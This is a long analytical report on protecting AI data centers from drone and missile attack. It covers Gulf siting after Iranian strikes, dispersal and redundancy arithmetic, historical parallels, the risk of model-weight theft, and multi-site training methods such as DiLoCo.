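American agencies disagreed at first about the damage. An early, low-confidence assessment by the Defense Intelligence Agency estimated that the attack had set back Iran's nuclear program by a few months. The CIA then said that rebuilding key facilities would take years, and the Pentagon estimated that the program had been set back by one to two years. Rafael Grossi, head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that Fordow's centrifuges were no longer operational. Iran kept his inspectors out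 of the plant in the months after the attack, so these judgments relied on intelligence, satellite images and calculations of the blast.

The American strike on Iran's Fordow enrichment plant shows that deep burial greatly reduces the number of enemies who can destroy a site. The United States needed seven bombers from a fleet of about 20 for the mission, which also hit a second plant, and no other country has an equivalent bomb and aircraft. Drones and ordinary missiles would not have reached the enrichment halls. But the attackers dropped their bombs down the ventilation shafts, and a gigawatt data center would need far larger openings than an enrichment plant does.

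Chips would probably survive such an attack better than centrifuges, which spin at extreme speeds and break when they shake. An enemy without a bunker-busting bomb could still shut the site down by hitting the cooling and power equipment outside. Burial is therefore better at saving the chips than at keeping them running. Saving them matters most to an owner who cannot buy replacements, such as a Russian or Chinese company under American export controls. Burial would also make deterrence by sabotage harder, because a rival could interrupt the work but not destroy the chips.

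### The cost of shooting down drones

Chris McGuire, a former official at the US National Security Council, said in March that building more in the Middle East might require "missile defence on data centers", as quoted in Bisnow's *Iran's Data Center Drone Strikes Preview Peril Ahead For Big Tech*. A defender can choose from weapons with very different prices. A Shahed drone costs an estimated $20,000–50,000, and public figures from around 2025 give these approximate costs for stopping one:

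| Defense | Cost per use | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot PAC-3 MSE missile | About $4 million | Manufacturer delivered about 600 in 2025 |
| Laser-guided rocket | $25,000–40,000 | Short range |
| Anti-aircraft gun | Up to thousands of dollars per burst | Covers only a few kilometers |
| Interceptor drone | $2,000–5,000 | Needs early detection and enough speed |
| Jamming | Almost nothing | Fails if the drone steers by camera or fiber-optic cable |

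A Patriot missile costs around a hundred times as much as the drone, while an interceptor drone can cost less than a tenth as much as the drone. Firing a Patriot would still make financial sense to protect a campus worth $30 billion or more. Supply is the harder limit, because only the expensive missiles in the table can stop a ballistic missile. Iran had launched 2,201 ballistic missiles by May 6, more than three times the number of PAC-3 MSEs that Lockheed Martin made in 2025.

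The defenses in the Gulf worked well by historical standards. Soliman reports that 253 of Iran's 5,208 drones and 150 of its ballistic missiles hit something. He concludes that defending AI data centers is "eminently feasible at present", but he counts every weapon that did not hit as intercepted, though some may have failed or missed.

A success rate of 95 percent is less reassuring for a single target. If each drone independently has a 5 percent chance of getting through, the chance that at least one of n drones does so is

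1 − 0.95ⁿ.

The chance that at least one drone gets through is about 51 percent for an attack of 14 drones and 92 percent for 50. To hold the risk from a 50-drone attack to 10 percent, the defender would have to stop about 99.8 percent of the drones. Concentrating defenses around the site should raise the interception rate above the national average, but a large simultaneous attack could overwhelm those defenses and lower it.

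Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) warns that reinforced buildings, jamming and air defense may not reliably protect a site against sustained swarms of cheap drones, and may not prevent disruption of the power infrastructure that supports it. Nets and walls complement air defense because they have to stop only the few drones that get past the guns.

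### Who defends a private site

A new Patriot battery with its missiles costs about $1.1 billion, or 2 to 4 percent of the price of a 1-gigawatt campus. A technology company could afford one but can't simply buy it, because governments control the sale of such systems and soldiers operate them. A battery stationed beside a data center is also unavailable to protect a city or an air base elsewhere.

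Soliman describes two ways Gulf governments could organize air defense for data centers. They could station defenses around each site, or include the sites in the national system that protects hospitals and power grids. He thinks the national option could cost more, because a whole country is harder to defend than a few points, and could let more weapons through if coverage is thin. Jesse Marks, whom Jones quotes, argues that data centers are no more vulnerable to ballistic missiles than the refineries and desalination plants that Gulf states have long defended.

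Stationing weapons at the site conflicts with the defender's legal duty to keep civilian objects away from military ones where feasible. An air-defense battery is a military objective, so an attacker may lawfully strike it, and a miss could hit the chillers next door.

In the United States, companies have little right to defend the airspace over their sites. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft and bans private jamming. At the end of 2025, Congress extended counter-drone powers to state and local police, but not to data center owners. Ukraine, by contrast, began a trial in November 2025 that lets companies running critical infrastructure form air-defense teams under military command.

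The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) proposes making AI data centers the 17th official sector of American critical infrastructure, with federal minimum standards for physical security. Those standards would determine what owners have to build, but not who buys the interceptors for air defense. Governments already pay for air defense from general taxes, and if they protect AI campuses for free, companies will have less reason to choose safer sites.

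### The dispute over building in the Gulf

A company could avoid some of these expenses by building farther from likely enemies. In May 2025 the United States announced agreements to build advanced AI data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. The attacks of March 2026 renewed debate about whether that was wise.

Brookings researchers list several risks of putting the most advanced AI abroad. A foreign intelligence service could steal model weights or sabotage the site, the host government could demand access under its own laws, and the host would gain influence over an American industry that could not easily move. They also argue that no agreement with a host government can guarantee a site's physical safety. They still accept some foreign sites, but want Washington to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries.

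Connor Martin, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, is more pessimistic about the Gulf. He argues that Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google cannot reasonably promise customers there that such disruptions will not happen again, and that the region will remain risky long after the war with Iran ends. National rules can make the danger worse. According to the foreign-policy magazine Responsible Statecraft, Gulf laws required sensitive government data to stay in the country, so governments could not legally follow the cloud companies' advice to move it when the attacks came.

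Soliman argues against retreating from the Gulf. He points out that Gulf states still have cheap energy, a good location between large markets, and government funds willing to spend $30–50 billion on a gigawatt of capacity. Those funds can wait decades for a return, so a few drone hits need not stop them from investing. He also cites Taiwan and South Korea, which built strategic industries under threat.

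Soliman's evidence on location is weak when applied to AI. He calculates that a signal takes 25–40 milliseconds to travel from the Gulf to South Asia and back, compared with 150–200 from the American East Coast, but delays of that size hardly matter for most AI services and don't matter at all for training.

Building in the Gulf saves a modest amount on energy. Latitude Media, an energy news outlet, puts industrial electricity in the Emirates and Saudi Arabia at five to six cents per kilowatt-hour, about half the American rate. A campus running at 1 gigawatt all year would save about $480 million a year, or 1 to 1.6 percent of its construction cost. The Gulf's strongest advantages are its capital and its ability to get power to large projects quickly.

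Insurance could cancel out the saving from cheap electricity. Martin points to its rising price, and according to a Semafor headline from April 1, the cost of war insurance in the Gulf rose 1,900 percent, or twentyfold. It may still be affordable if the original price was very low. But if war cover reached 1 percent of a campus's value each year, it would cost $300–500 million per gigawatt annually, about as much as the cheap electricity saves.

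Investors have mostly stayed so far. Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* reported during the war's early phase that the conflict had affected only a handful of the Gulf's 233 data centers. Brookfield Asset Management confirmed a $20 billion data center partnership with Qatar. In The Washington Post's *Middle East's data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, the developer of the Abu Dhabi campus said it would deliver the first 200 megawatts in the fourth quarter of 2026. But both companies have money in the projects, and Soliman acknowledges that some American technology companies were waiting to see how the war developed.

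The two sides disagree more about location than about design. Soliman wants new projects in the Gulf to spread gigawatts of capacity across more than one cluster, have spare power and cooling, and include physical protection from the start. He also predicts underground data centers there in Combs's *UAE plans for AI unaffected by Iranian threat to region*. The Emirates' decision to redesign their campus suggests that even a government committed to building in the Gulf no longer trusts the original plan. Both sides' arguments weigh against building a conventional gigawatt campus within range of Iranian drones.

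### Building at home or in remote places

Building in the United States puts a campus out of range of Iranian drones and most conventional missiles, but an enemy could still try to attack it with drones smuggled into the country. Bisnow points out that Ukraine has launched smuggled short-range drones inside Russia, and has also hit targets more than 1,000 miles inside the country with long-range drones. In June 2025, Ukraine used drones hidden in trucks to attack several Russian air bases at once, including one in Siberia more than 4,000 kilometers from Ukraine.

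An attacker must still use scarcer weapons or take more risks to hit a distant site. A long flight gives the defender more time to detect a drone, and an attempt to smuggle drones close to the site can fail before the first launch. An isolated site also puts fewer neighbors in danger and makes a suspicious truck easier to notice, especially if the site is inside an existing military fence. The US Army has sought developers to build data centers on its bases. However, a remote site needs a longer power line, has fewer local workers, and often depends on a single fiber route that is easy to cut.

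Russia has less choice. In November, its digital minister, Maksut Shadaev, estimated that about 80 percent of the country's data centers are in Moscow and named the Urals among the regions with electricity for new ones, according to *Российские серверы предлагают увести под землю, чтобы не отдавать их зарубежным площадкам* (Савенко, 2026). Parts of the Urals are already within reach of Ukrainian drones. Shadaev said he would rather see data centers move underground than abroad. But a decree President Vladimir Putin signed on November 2 lets a government commission authorize the use of foreign data centers, according to Slashdot. A foreign site is safer only as long as the attacker is unwilling to bring another country into the war.

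### Data centers in the sea

An underwater data center solves the cooling problem because seawater carries the heat away through the vessel's wall or a heat exchanger. Microsoft tested the idea off Scotland from 2018 to 2020 with 864 servers in a sealed cylinder that used up to 240 kilowatts. The servers failed at one-eighth the rate of comparable ones on land, probably because the cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen and had no people inside. Microsoft later said it had no plans to build more.

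China has gone further. The company Highlander runs underwater modules off Hainan and has been building a site near Shanghai. That site has a planned capacity of 24 megawatts and a cost of 1.6 billion yuan, about $9 million per megawatt. It would take more than 40 such sites to reach a gigawatt.

Water protects submerged servers from aerial drones and most missiles, but submarines, divers and underwater drones can reach them. The power and data cables are easier targets, since even a ship dragging an anchor can cut one. Repairs are slow because the operator may have to raise a whole module to replace a part. Underwater data centers would suit a country that can control its coastal waters, but they offer little protection against an enemy with a stronger navy.

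### Data centers in orbit

Orbital data centers would run on sunlight and exchange data by laser or radio. The American company Starcloud launched a satellite with one Nvidia H100 in November 2025 and used it to train a very small language model. Google announced the same month that it would launch two test satellites carrying its own AI chips by early 2027. SpaceX asked American regulators in January 2026 for permission to launch up to a million satellites for computing. The test hardware announced in these projects is many thousands of times smaller than Colossus 2.

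A satellite has to radiate away all its heat because a vacuum has no air or water to carry it off. A panel at 60 degrees Celsius that radiates from both sides loses about 1,250 watts per square meter, ignoring the sunlight it absorbs. A gigawatt of computing would need about 0.8 square kilometers of these panels, plus more than 3 square kilometers of solar cells. SpaceX aims for 100 kilowatts of computing per tonne of satellite, so a gigawatt would require 10,000 tonnes. Launching that mass at the list price of SpaceX's Falcon Heavy rocket, about $1,500 per kilogram, would cost $15 billion. Google estimated that launch prices would have to fall below $200 per kilogram for computing in orbit to make economic sense, and expected prices that low no earlier than the mid-2030s.

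No drone can reach orbit, and few countries have weapons that can. The United States, Russia, China and India have each destroyed one of their own satellites in a test. Using ground-launched missiles to shoot down thousands of small satellites one at a time would be expensive. A large constellation would also withstand the loss of a few satellites far better than a campus would withstand the loss of its substation.

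Debris is a greater danger. Russia's test in November 2021 created more than 1,500 trackable pieces, each of which can destroy another satellite. Computing satellites would be especially exposed if they crowded into the narrow band of orbits that stay in almost constant sunlight, as Google plans for its satellites. A nuclear explosion in space could damage many satellites at once. An American test in 1962 disabled about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, and in 2024 the United States said that Russia was developing a nuclear anti-satellite weapon. An attacker would also harm its own satellites and those of neutral countries, which may deter China more than it would deter a country with few satellites of its own.

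## Spreading out and keeping spares

No protective measure makes a single site safe from a strong enemy, so a builder may plan to keep working after losing some sites. It can disperse its capacity over several places, so that one attack destroys only part of it, and it can add redundancy, which means keeping spare copies or spare capacity that can take over after a loss. A builder can do one without the other. Moving half its chips to a campus 500 kilometers away disperses them but provides no spare, while building a second full campus next door provides a spare but leaves both campuses exposed to an attack that could destroy them together.

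### The arithmetic of four strikes

In this example, which uses invented numbers, an attacker makes four strikes, each with an independent 80 percent chance of destroying the site it hits.

If the owner has ten equal sites that can work independently, the attacker attacks four of them and destroys 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 on average. The owner keeps 68 percent of its capacity on average, and never less than 60 percent.

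If the owner instead has two full copies of one large site, the attacker can strike each copy twice. A copy survives both strikes with a probability of 0.2² = 4 percent. The chance that at least one copy survives is

1 − (1 − 0.04)² ≈ 8 percent,

although the owner has paid for everything twice.

Dispersal helps only a system that tolerates losing parts. If the ten sites must all work in step, losing one stops the other nine, so the system survives only if all four strikes fail. The chance of that is 0.2⁴ = 0.16 percent, the same as for a single campus struck four times.

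An owner whose work needs ten sites can buy that tolerance by building extra ones:

| Design | Equipment bought | Result after four strikes |
|---|---|---|
| One campus | 1× | 0.16% chance of survival |
| Two full copies | 2× | 8% chance that at least one survives |
| Ten independent sites | 1× | 68% of capacity left on average |
| Ten sites, all needed | 1× | 0.16% chance that the system still works |
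| Twelve sites, any ten needed | 1.2× | 18% chance that the system still works |
| Fourteen sites, any ten needed | 1.4× | The system always still works |

Fourteen small sites cost less than two full copies and give far better protection, because four strikes can destroy at most four sites, leaving at least ten. That guarantee no longer holds if the attacker has more than four weapons. Against eight strikes, the chance that at least ten sites survive is only about 6 percent.

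The example also assumes that the sites share nothing an attacker could hit. If all of them depend on one substation or one network hub, a single strike there can stop the whole system.

Inference is close to the case of ten independent sites. A training run that waits for every group of chips is closer to the case where all ten must work, unless its software can continue without a lost site.

### The Emirati redesign

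In May 2025, the presidents of the United States and the United Arab Emirates unveiled a planned 5-gigawatt AI campus on a single site of ten square miles (26 square kilometers) in Abu Dhabi. The Emirati AI company G42 would build it, according to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025). American cloud companies were to use the campus to serve customers within 3,200 kilometers, an area with nearly half the world's population.

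That plan is now changing, according to *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a Reuters report of September 11, 2026, published by The Straits Times. Officials began their review soon after Iran started firing at its Gulf neighbors. Four people told Reuters that the project would probably become a network of data centers across the country.

The first phase, a $30 billion, 1-gigawatt cluster called Stargate UAE, is expected to go ahead at the original site with added protection from air attack. The other 4 gigawatts would probably go to several locations. Officials are considering building some data centers underground and putting those with the most sensitive data, such as the military's, inside mountains. The redesign also includes interceptors for drones and missiles, jamming equipment and probably blast-resistant concrete, with backup power and cooling.

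The evidence for this is good but incomplete. Reuters spoke to six people, including an American official, a Western diplomat and industry executives, but named none of them. It could not determine how close the Emirates were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. G42 said work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were "subject to continuous review" for security and resilience. This doesn't confirm the redesign, but it doesn't rule it out either, because the first phase can proceed on schedule while planners move the rest.

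The head of Dubai Airports told the Financial Times that the city's new airport may put some facilities underground (Warner 2026, *UAE infrastructure moves underground*), which also suggests that Emirati planners are thinking this way.

The redesign would limit the damage from one successful attack more than it would reduce the chance of an attack. If the builder split the remaining 4 gigawatts equally among eight sites, losing one would remove a tenth of the total capacity. The first phase would still hold a fifth of the capacity in one place. Two people confirmed to Reuters that the site is near Al Dhafra Air Base, which hosts American troops and came under attack during the war. New sites could be farther from military bases, but the whole country is within range of Iranian missiles and drones. Sites in the mountains of the north and northeast would be closer to Iran than Abu Dhabi is,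 so defenders there would have less warning.

Dispersal suits the campus's original purpose, because a cloud company can serve customers from eight sites almost as well as from one. A developer that wanted all 5 gigawatts for a single training run would lose more by spreading out.

### What Amazon's customers lost and kept

Amazon's cloud in the Gulf was dispersed and redundant before the war, but only over short distances. Each of its regions has at least three zones, and Fortune (2026) reports that a region's zones are all within 100 kilometers of one another.

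Zones are close together so that they can hold identical copies of data at all times. When a bank records a payment in two zones at once, it has to wait for the farther one to confirm. A signal in optical fiber travels 100 kilometers and back in about 1 millisecond, but 5,000 kilometers and back takes about 50 milliseconds. A copy on another continent therefore usually lags behind. If the last distant copy is a day old, the customer can lose a day of records.

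This design works well against a fire or a power failure, which seldom affects two zones at once, but less well against an attacker, who can choose to hit several. In Bahrain, the strike in March damaged one facility. In April a second zone failed and the whole region went offline, according to *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery* (Markovic, 2026).

On September 15, Amazon announced that it could not restore any data held only in Bahrain. CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss* quotes Amazon's statement that the damage there "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ [availability zone] services are designed to withstand". In the Emirates, Amazon permanently lost the data in one zone but kept working on the other two.

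Customers with copies of their data elsewhere did much better. Soon after the attacks, Amazon told customers to restore their systems from remote backups and move their work to regions such as Europe, the United States or Asia, according to TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*. By September most had done so, using backups or data they could still reach. Amazon said it had "exhausted every option" for restoring anything in Bahrain that customers had not moved before the region went offline, according to Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026).

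Amazon has not said how many customers lost data permanently, or how much they lost, so "most" could still exclude many customers. But the sequence of events in Bahrain suggests that the nearby zones were useful even though they eventually failed. They kept the region partly running for about a month, during which customers could copy their data abroad. Bahrain's main island is only about 50 kilometers long, so sites within the country could not have been far apart.

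### Ukraine's move to foreign clouds

Ukraine's government made distant copies of its data at the start of Russia's full-scale invasion. Until February 2022, Ukrainian law kept state data out of the public cloud, and the government ran its systems on servers in its own buildings. Parliament changed the law on February 17, a week before the invasion. Microsoft's *Defending Ukraine* (2022) reports that an early Russian missile attack targeted a government data center, and that within ten weeks the ministries had moved many of their most important systems and records to clouds hosted elsewhere in Europe.

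Amazon helped by sending suitcase-sized storage devices through Poland, and officials copied land, tax and other records onto them. The company said that by the end of 2022 it had helped move about 10 petabytes, or 10 million gigabytes, from Ukrainian ministries, universities and businesses. Physical devices made sense because sending that much data over a connection of 1 gigabit per second would take about two and a half years.

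Both companies had a commercial interest in presenting the cloud as a refuge, but Ukraine's state services did keep running through years of missile attacks. The legal change mattered as much as the equipment, because Gulf governments without a similar change could not lawfully take the same step in 2026.

Copying an AI model abroad would be far easier than finding somewhere to run it. At 1 gigabit per second, sending the 670-gigabyte weights of a model the size of DeepSeek v3 would take about an hour and a half. But running the model requires a computing cluster, and few spare ones exist. Keeping spare computing capacity is therefore much more expensive than keeping spare copies of the weights.

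### Aircraft factories and railways in 1944

In the last week of February 1944, American bombers concentrated on German aircraft plants. Germany responded by dispersing its aircraft industry, breaking up 27 large airframe complexes into about 700 smaller plants, some of them in tunnels and mines.

The main evidence on the results comes from the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Over-all Report (European War)* (1945) and its accompanying summary. The American government set up the Survey in November 1944 to study what the bombing had achieved, and its staff examined German production records and questioned the managers. They found that the German air force accepted 39,807 aircraft in 1944, compared with 15,596 in 1942, before the heavy attacks on the plants. It even accepted more in March 1944 than in January.

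Dispersal was only one cause of this increase. The industry also worked longer hours, used idle capacity, and shifted from bombers to fighters, which took less labor and material to build. Many machine tools survived under collapsed roofs, so workers could dig them out and move them. AI chips may be harder to salvage after a fire.

The smaller plants also created a new weakness. A large complex had made many of its own parts on site, whereas the dispersed plants had to send parts to one another and to assembly lines by rail. Allied bombers attacked the German railways heavily from September 1944. Weekly freight car loadings fell from about 900,000 in mid-August to 214,000 in early March 1945, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey, and finished parts could no longer reach the plants that needed them.

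Fuel was a bigger problem because Germany made most of its aviation fuel in large synthetic-oil plants, which were much harder to divide than aircraft factories. Allied bombing cut the plants' monthly output from 175,000 tons in April 1944 to 5,000 tons in September, which left Germany with too little fuel to fly its new fighters.

An owner of dispersed data centers would face the same difficulty, because an enemy that cannot destroy every building can attack the electricity or fiber they share. The effect on a synchronized training run could be quicker, because chips waiting for data from another site stop almost at once, while a factory can work for days from a stock of parts.

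### Baran's network

The engineer Paul Baran studied how a communications network could keep working after a nuclear attack. He published the work in *On Distributed Communications* (1964), a series of reports for RAND, a research organization that advised the US Air Force.

Baran compared three network layouts. In a centralized network, every station connects to one hub, so destroying the hub cuts off everyone. A decentralized network has several hubs, and destroying one cuts off a large group of stations. In a distributed network, each station connects to several neighbors, so a message can take another route when one fails.

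He measured the strength of a network by the share of stations that survived an attack and could still communicate with the largest group of surviving stations. He measured redundancy by the number of links per station in a very large network. A network with just enough links to connect every station has a redundancy level of 1, and a square grid has a level of 2.

In Baran's simulated attacks, a redundancy level of about 3 was enough for most surviving stations to still reach one another, and additional links brought little further benefit. But as he increased the strength of the attack, the network lost little connectivity up to a certain point and then broke up quickly.

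Baran's result suggests that ten data centers need around 30 links, compared with the minimum of nine needed to connect them, although his networks were much larger. The extra fiber is affordable, since even three times Epoch AI's estimate for a dedicated network would be less than 3 percent of construction costs. But the links must follow separate routes, because one excavator or bomb can cut two cables that cross the same bridge.

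A mesh of links keeps the surviving sites connected, but it does not replace the computing capacity of the lost ones. The remaining links may also be too slow for training. Baran's network could send a message by a longer route and deliver it late, but a training run slows down if all its traffic has to share the few links that remain.

### Equipment, guards and cables

Splitting a campus into separate sites duplicates much of what its halls used to share, such as the substation and the technicians. The operator also has to keep spare pumps and transformers at each site or wait for a truck to bring them.

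Security costs rise too. If a builder divides a square campus into n smaller squares with the same total area, the total length of fence grows by a factor of √n. The original Emirati campus, drawn as a square, would have a perimeter of about 20 kilometers, while ten squares with the same total area would need about 64 kilometers of fence. Each new site also needs at least one guard post, and staffing a post day and night takes about five full-time workers. Air defense is even more expensive to duplicate. Ten Patriot batteries, one for each site, would cost about $11 billion.

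Spare computing capacity gets cheaper as sites get smaller. At Stargate UAE's price of $30 billion per gigawatt, a full spare for a 1-gigawatt campus costs another $30 billion. If the same capacity is divided among ten sites, one spare site costs about $3 billion plus the duplicated equipment. The owner can use the spare for work that can wait, such as experiments, and stop that work when another site fails.

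An inference provider can also spread its spare capacity across all its sites. To lose four sites in ten without turning customers away, it must use no more than 60 percent of its total capacity in normal times. A provider that runs every site close to its limit risks overloading the remaining sites when it moves work from the lost ones, as may have happened at Yandex after the first Ukrainian strike.

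Whether dispersal is worth its price depends on how likely an attack is. As a rough example, suppose that dispersal adds 10 percent to the price of a $30 billion campus and that the attacker makes the four strikes described above. A single campus would almost certainly be a total loss. Ten sites costing $33 billion would lose 32 percent of their value on average, or about $10.6 billion. Dispersal then saves about $19.4 billion in an attack and costs $3 billion in advance, so it is worthwhile if the chance of such an attack during the campus's life exceeds about 15 percent. The 10 percent surcharge is invented, and the calculation leaves out lost revenue, but the result suggests why a builder in the Emirates might disperse while one in Texas does not.

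Long cables remain exposed however much the builder spends on the sites, because an operator cannot guard hundreds of kilometers of buried fiber. Undersea cables are even harder to protect. In November 2024, two telecom cables in the Baltic Sea failed within two days, and investigators examined whether a Chinese cargo ship had cut them by dragging its anchor. If Iran carried out its threat against the Gulf's cables, a country that keeps its spare capacity abroad could lose access to it even if the foreign data center were undamaged.

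### More copies of the weights to steal

Each additional site that runs a model is also another place where its weights could be stolen. A rival that stole them would have the trained model without paying to train it.

The standard work on the theft of model weights is RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues. It describes 38 ways to steal weights, including hacking, bribing employees and entering the building, and defines five levels of security. The highest is meant to stop the best-resourced operations of the most capable states. Nevo and colleagues thought reaching it would take about five years and help from national security agencies. One of their main recommendations is to concentrate all copies of the weights on a small number of closely monitored systems, whereas a builder trying to survive bombing would spread the copies out.

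The probabilities pull in opposite directions because a bomber has to destroy every copy, while a thief needs only one. Suppose, again as an illustration, that each site has a 2 percent chance per year of losing the weights to a thief. With ten sites, the chance of at least one theft is

1 − 0.98¹⁰ ≈ 18 percent per year.

The true increase would be smaller if the main danger were a flaw in software shared by all the sites, since a hacker could exploit it even if there were only one site. If the main danger were bribed technicians or stolen hardware, the increase would be larger, because a builder with many sites has more employees and entrances to watch and may put some sites in less trustworthy countries.

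Later security work has tried to make theft slow enough to notice. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had begun to limit how much data could leave the systems that hold its weights. The method relies on the large size of the weight file. At 1 megabit per second, copying 670 gigabytes would take about 62 days, but the same connection could carry about 20 answers of 1,000 words each every second. A small inference site needs less outgoing traffic than a large one, so its operator can set a lower limit. The lower limit partly offsets the risk from having more sites, unless a thief breaks into several and takes a different piece of the file from each.

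The limit is much harder to apply to a training run spread over several sites, because the sites have to exchange huge quantities of data during training and a thief could try to hide the weights in that traffic. The SL5 Task Force, a group formed to turn RAND's highest security level into practical designs, therefore has a harder problem if the protected system covers several campuses than if it occupies one.

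A spare copy that nobody is running is easier to protect. The owner can encrypt it and keep the key elsewhere. The owner can also split the key into shares and store them in different places, using a method that the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in *How to Share a Secret* (1979). For example, the owner can make five shares so that any three can rebuild the key but two reveal nothing about it. The owner can then lose two shares to bombing or theft without losing the key or revealing it.

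Encryption of this kind does not protect a copy in use, because the chips can only calculate with decrypted weights. Some newer chips can keep the weights encrypted until they are inside the processor, which blocks many thefts by people with access to the building, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around such protections. The added risk from dispersal therefore comes mainly from the sites that run the model. That risk is greater for an unreleased model that has so far been kept at one site than for a model already offered to the public, because OpenAI and Anthropic run their public models in data centers that belong to several companies.

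## Training one model at many sites

A company that disperses its data centers can keep serving customers after losing some of the sites, but training is harder to disperse because the copies of the model have to stay in sync. Whether dispersal protects a training run depends on how much data the sites must exchange and whether the others can continue when one fails.

In *Distributed and Decentralised Training*, Kryś, Sharma and Egan (2025) proposed calling multi-site training "distributed" when one organization coordinates a run across distant sites, and "decentralized" when many parties contribute hardware and no central body coordinates them. Epoch AI calls both "decentralized". A government or company preparing for war would mostly want distributed training, to keep control of the sites. But both kinds use the same algorithms, so experiments with volunteers also show what a company could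 do over poor connections.

### How several sites make one update

Developers usually split a run between sites by data parallelism, which they already use among groups of chips on a single campus. Each site holds a full copy of the model and processes a share of every batch in proportion to its computing capacity. The sites then exchange gradients and all make the same update.

The chips within a site divide the work further, often by splitting the model itself. Some of these methods can tolerate delays of only a few microseconds. A signal takes about 5 microseconds to travel one kilometer through fiber, so developers keep that part of the work on one campus.

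Between sites, the exchange takes

synchronization time = distance delay + data volume ÷ bandwidth.

Synchronization time is the distance delay, which is the time a signal needs to cross the network, plus the time needed to transmit the data. Extra cables add bandwidth, which shortens the transmission time but not the distance delay. If the sites cannot compute during the exchange, all their chips sit idle for the whole synchronization time.

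### Epoch AI's network of 23 sites

In 2025, Epoch AI worked out what a 10-gigawatt training run would need if no single site could supply the power. It found 23 gas power plants in the eastern United States that each had 300 to 800 megawatts to spare. In its example, a developer builds a data center near each plant and connects the data centers in a ring with 4,800 kilometers of fiber. Together the sites hold about 3.7 million GPUs.

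The imaginary model has 72 trillion parameters, about 100 times as many as DeepSeek v3. It trains for 100 days on 2,000 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Larger batches would mean fewer exchanges, but above a certain size they improve each update very little. Epoch AI estimated that size at 1.1 billion tokens. The run then needs about 1.8 million updates, which leaves

100 days ÷ 1.8 million ≈ 4.8 seconds

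for each batch. Epoch AI wanted synchronization to add no more than 5 percent to that, or about a quarter of a second.

The distance delay around the ring is 24 milliseconds. At 16 bits per parameter, the gradients amount to about 1.15 petabits (1.15 million billion bits), and each link carries 6 petabits per second in both directions. One exchange therefore takes

0.024 + 1.15 ÷ 6 ≈ 0.22 seconds.

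This calculation counts the data only once because half of the traffic travels around the ring in each direction. Even if the chips were idle during the exchange, the run would take only four or five days longer than at a single site.

Most of that delay comes from the volume of data. If the ring were 20,000 kilometers long and had the same bandwidth, an exchange would take about 0.29 seconds, or 6 percent of the time a batch takes. A builder who expects attack could therefore put the sites much farther apart and lose little speed, as long as they could lay the fiber.

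Each link would have 30 times the capacity of the transatlantic cable MAREA. Epoch AI estimates the whole network would cost $410 million, about $290 million for the buried fiber and $120 million for switches. That would add less than half a percent to the roughly $90 billion cost of building the data centers, which doesn't include another $150 billion for the racks inside them.

Epoch AI chose this layout to reach spare electricity, so it is not ideal for war. If an attacker cuts the ring once, every site can still reach the others, but a second cut splits the network in two. A second ring along a different route would cost roughly the same as the first, and the two together would cost less than 1 percent of the cost of construction.

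Despite the low cost of the network, Epoch AI expects companies to prefer large campuses, which are simpler to build and run and suit any training method. It expects them to split a run only when they cannot get enough power in one place, probably at totals above 10 gigawatts. Its reasons for splitting all concern electricity and room to grow, but the threat of attack could also lead a builder to split a run that would fit on one campus.

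### Exchanging results less often

A builder that lacks or loses such fiber can have the sites exchange results less often. Google DeepMind researchers introduced the best-known method, DiLoCo (short for Distributed Low-Communication), in 2023.

In each round, all M sites start with the same parameters, θ. Site m makes H ordinary updates using only its own data and ends with different parameters, θₘ. It then calculates how far its copy has moved:

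Δₘ = θ − θₘ.

The sites average these differences and treat the average as a single large gradient. A second optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into updates, applies this gradient to the shared model. This optimizer has momentum, so each update includes part of the updates from earlier rounds. Momentum gives much better models than only averaging the sites' parameters.

According to Epoch AI, the DiLoCo paper found that sites could make up to 500 updates between exchanges with only a small loss of quality. In the 23-site example, that would put 40 minutes between exchanges. Each exchange could then take two minutes and stay within the same 5 percent limit, so about 10 terabits per second would be enough, a twentieth of MAREA's capacity. However, the evidence falls far short of a model as large as the one in this example, because published runs with DiLoCo and its variants have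 used models at most about a thousandth the size.

DiLoCo reduces the total traffic but still sends it in bursts. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into fragments and exchanges them at different times. A site keeps training while a fragment is in transit and adopts the combined version a few steps later. The builder can also round each number to fewer bits before sending it.

These versions still synchronize all the sites, so a slow or disabled site can delay the rest. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo* describes one possible solution, in which sites accept an approximate average instead of waiting for an exact one. Its largest tests used models of about a billion parameters.

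### Continuing when a site fails

Google's newer method, Decoupled DiLoCo, is designed to keep training running through failures. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) describes how the method divides the chips into separate groups called learners. Each learner trains at its own pace, while a program called the syncer collects fragments of the model from the learners, combines them, and sends the result back.

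The syncer can work without input from every learner. In most of the tests it needed only one, but it waited briefly for others when this would not delay training. If a learner fails, the syncer gives its contribution a weight of zero and the others continue. A learner that returns after a long absence copies the current state from a healthy one.

In a test with chips of two generations, the short wait produced a model almost as good as waiting for all eight learners did, and no learner sat idle. The average score on vision tests was 37.0 with the short wait, 37.6 when the syncer waited for all eight, and 25.7 when it moved on as soon as one reported.

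Google DeepMind's announcement, Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, highlighted two large improvements. Decoupled DiLoCo needed 0.84 gigabits per second between data centers instead of 198, and spent 88 percent of its time on useful work instead of 27 percent. Both comparisons come from simulations, and the full paper makes the advantage look smaller:

| Measure | Ordinary data parallelism | Decoupled DiLoCo | Evidence |
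|---|---|---|---|
| Bandwidth for eight data centers | 198 gigabits per second | 0.84 with values rounded to 4 bits, 3.3 with 16 bits | Simulation |
| Useful work with 1.2 million chips | 27%, or 58% if the software can drop failed chips | 88% | Simulation |
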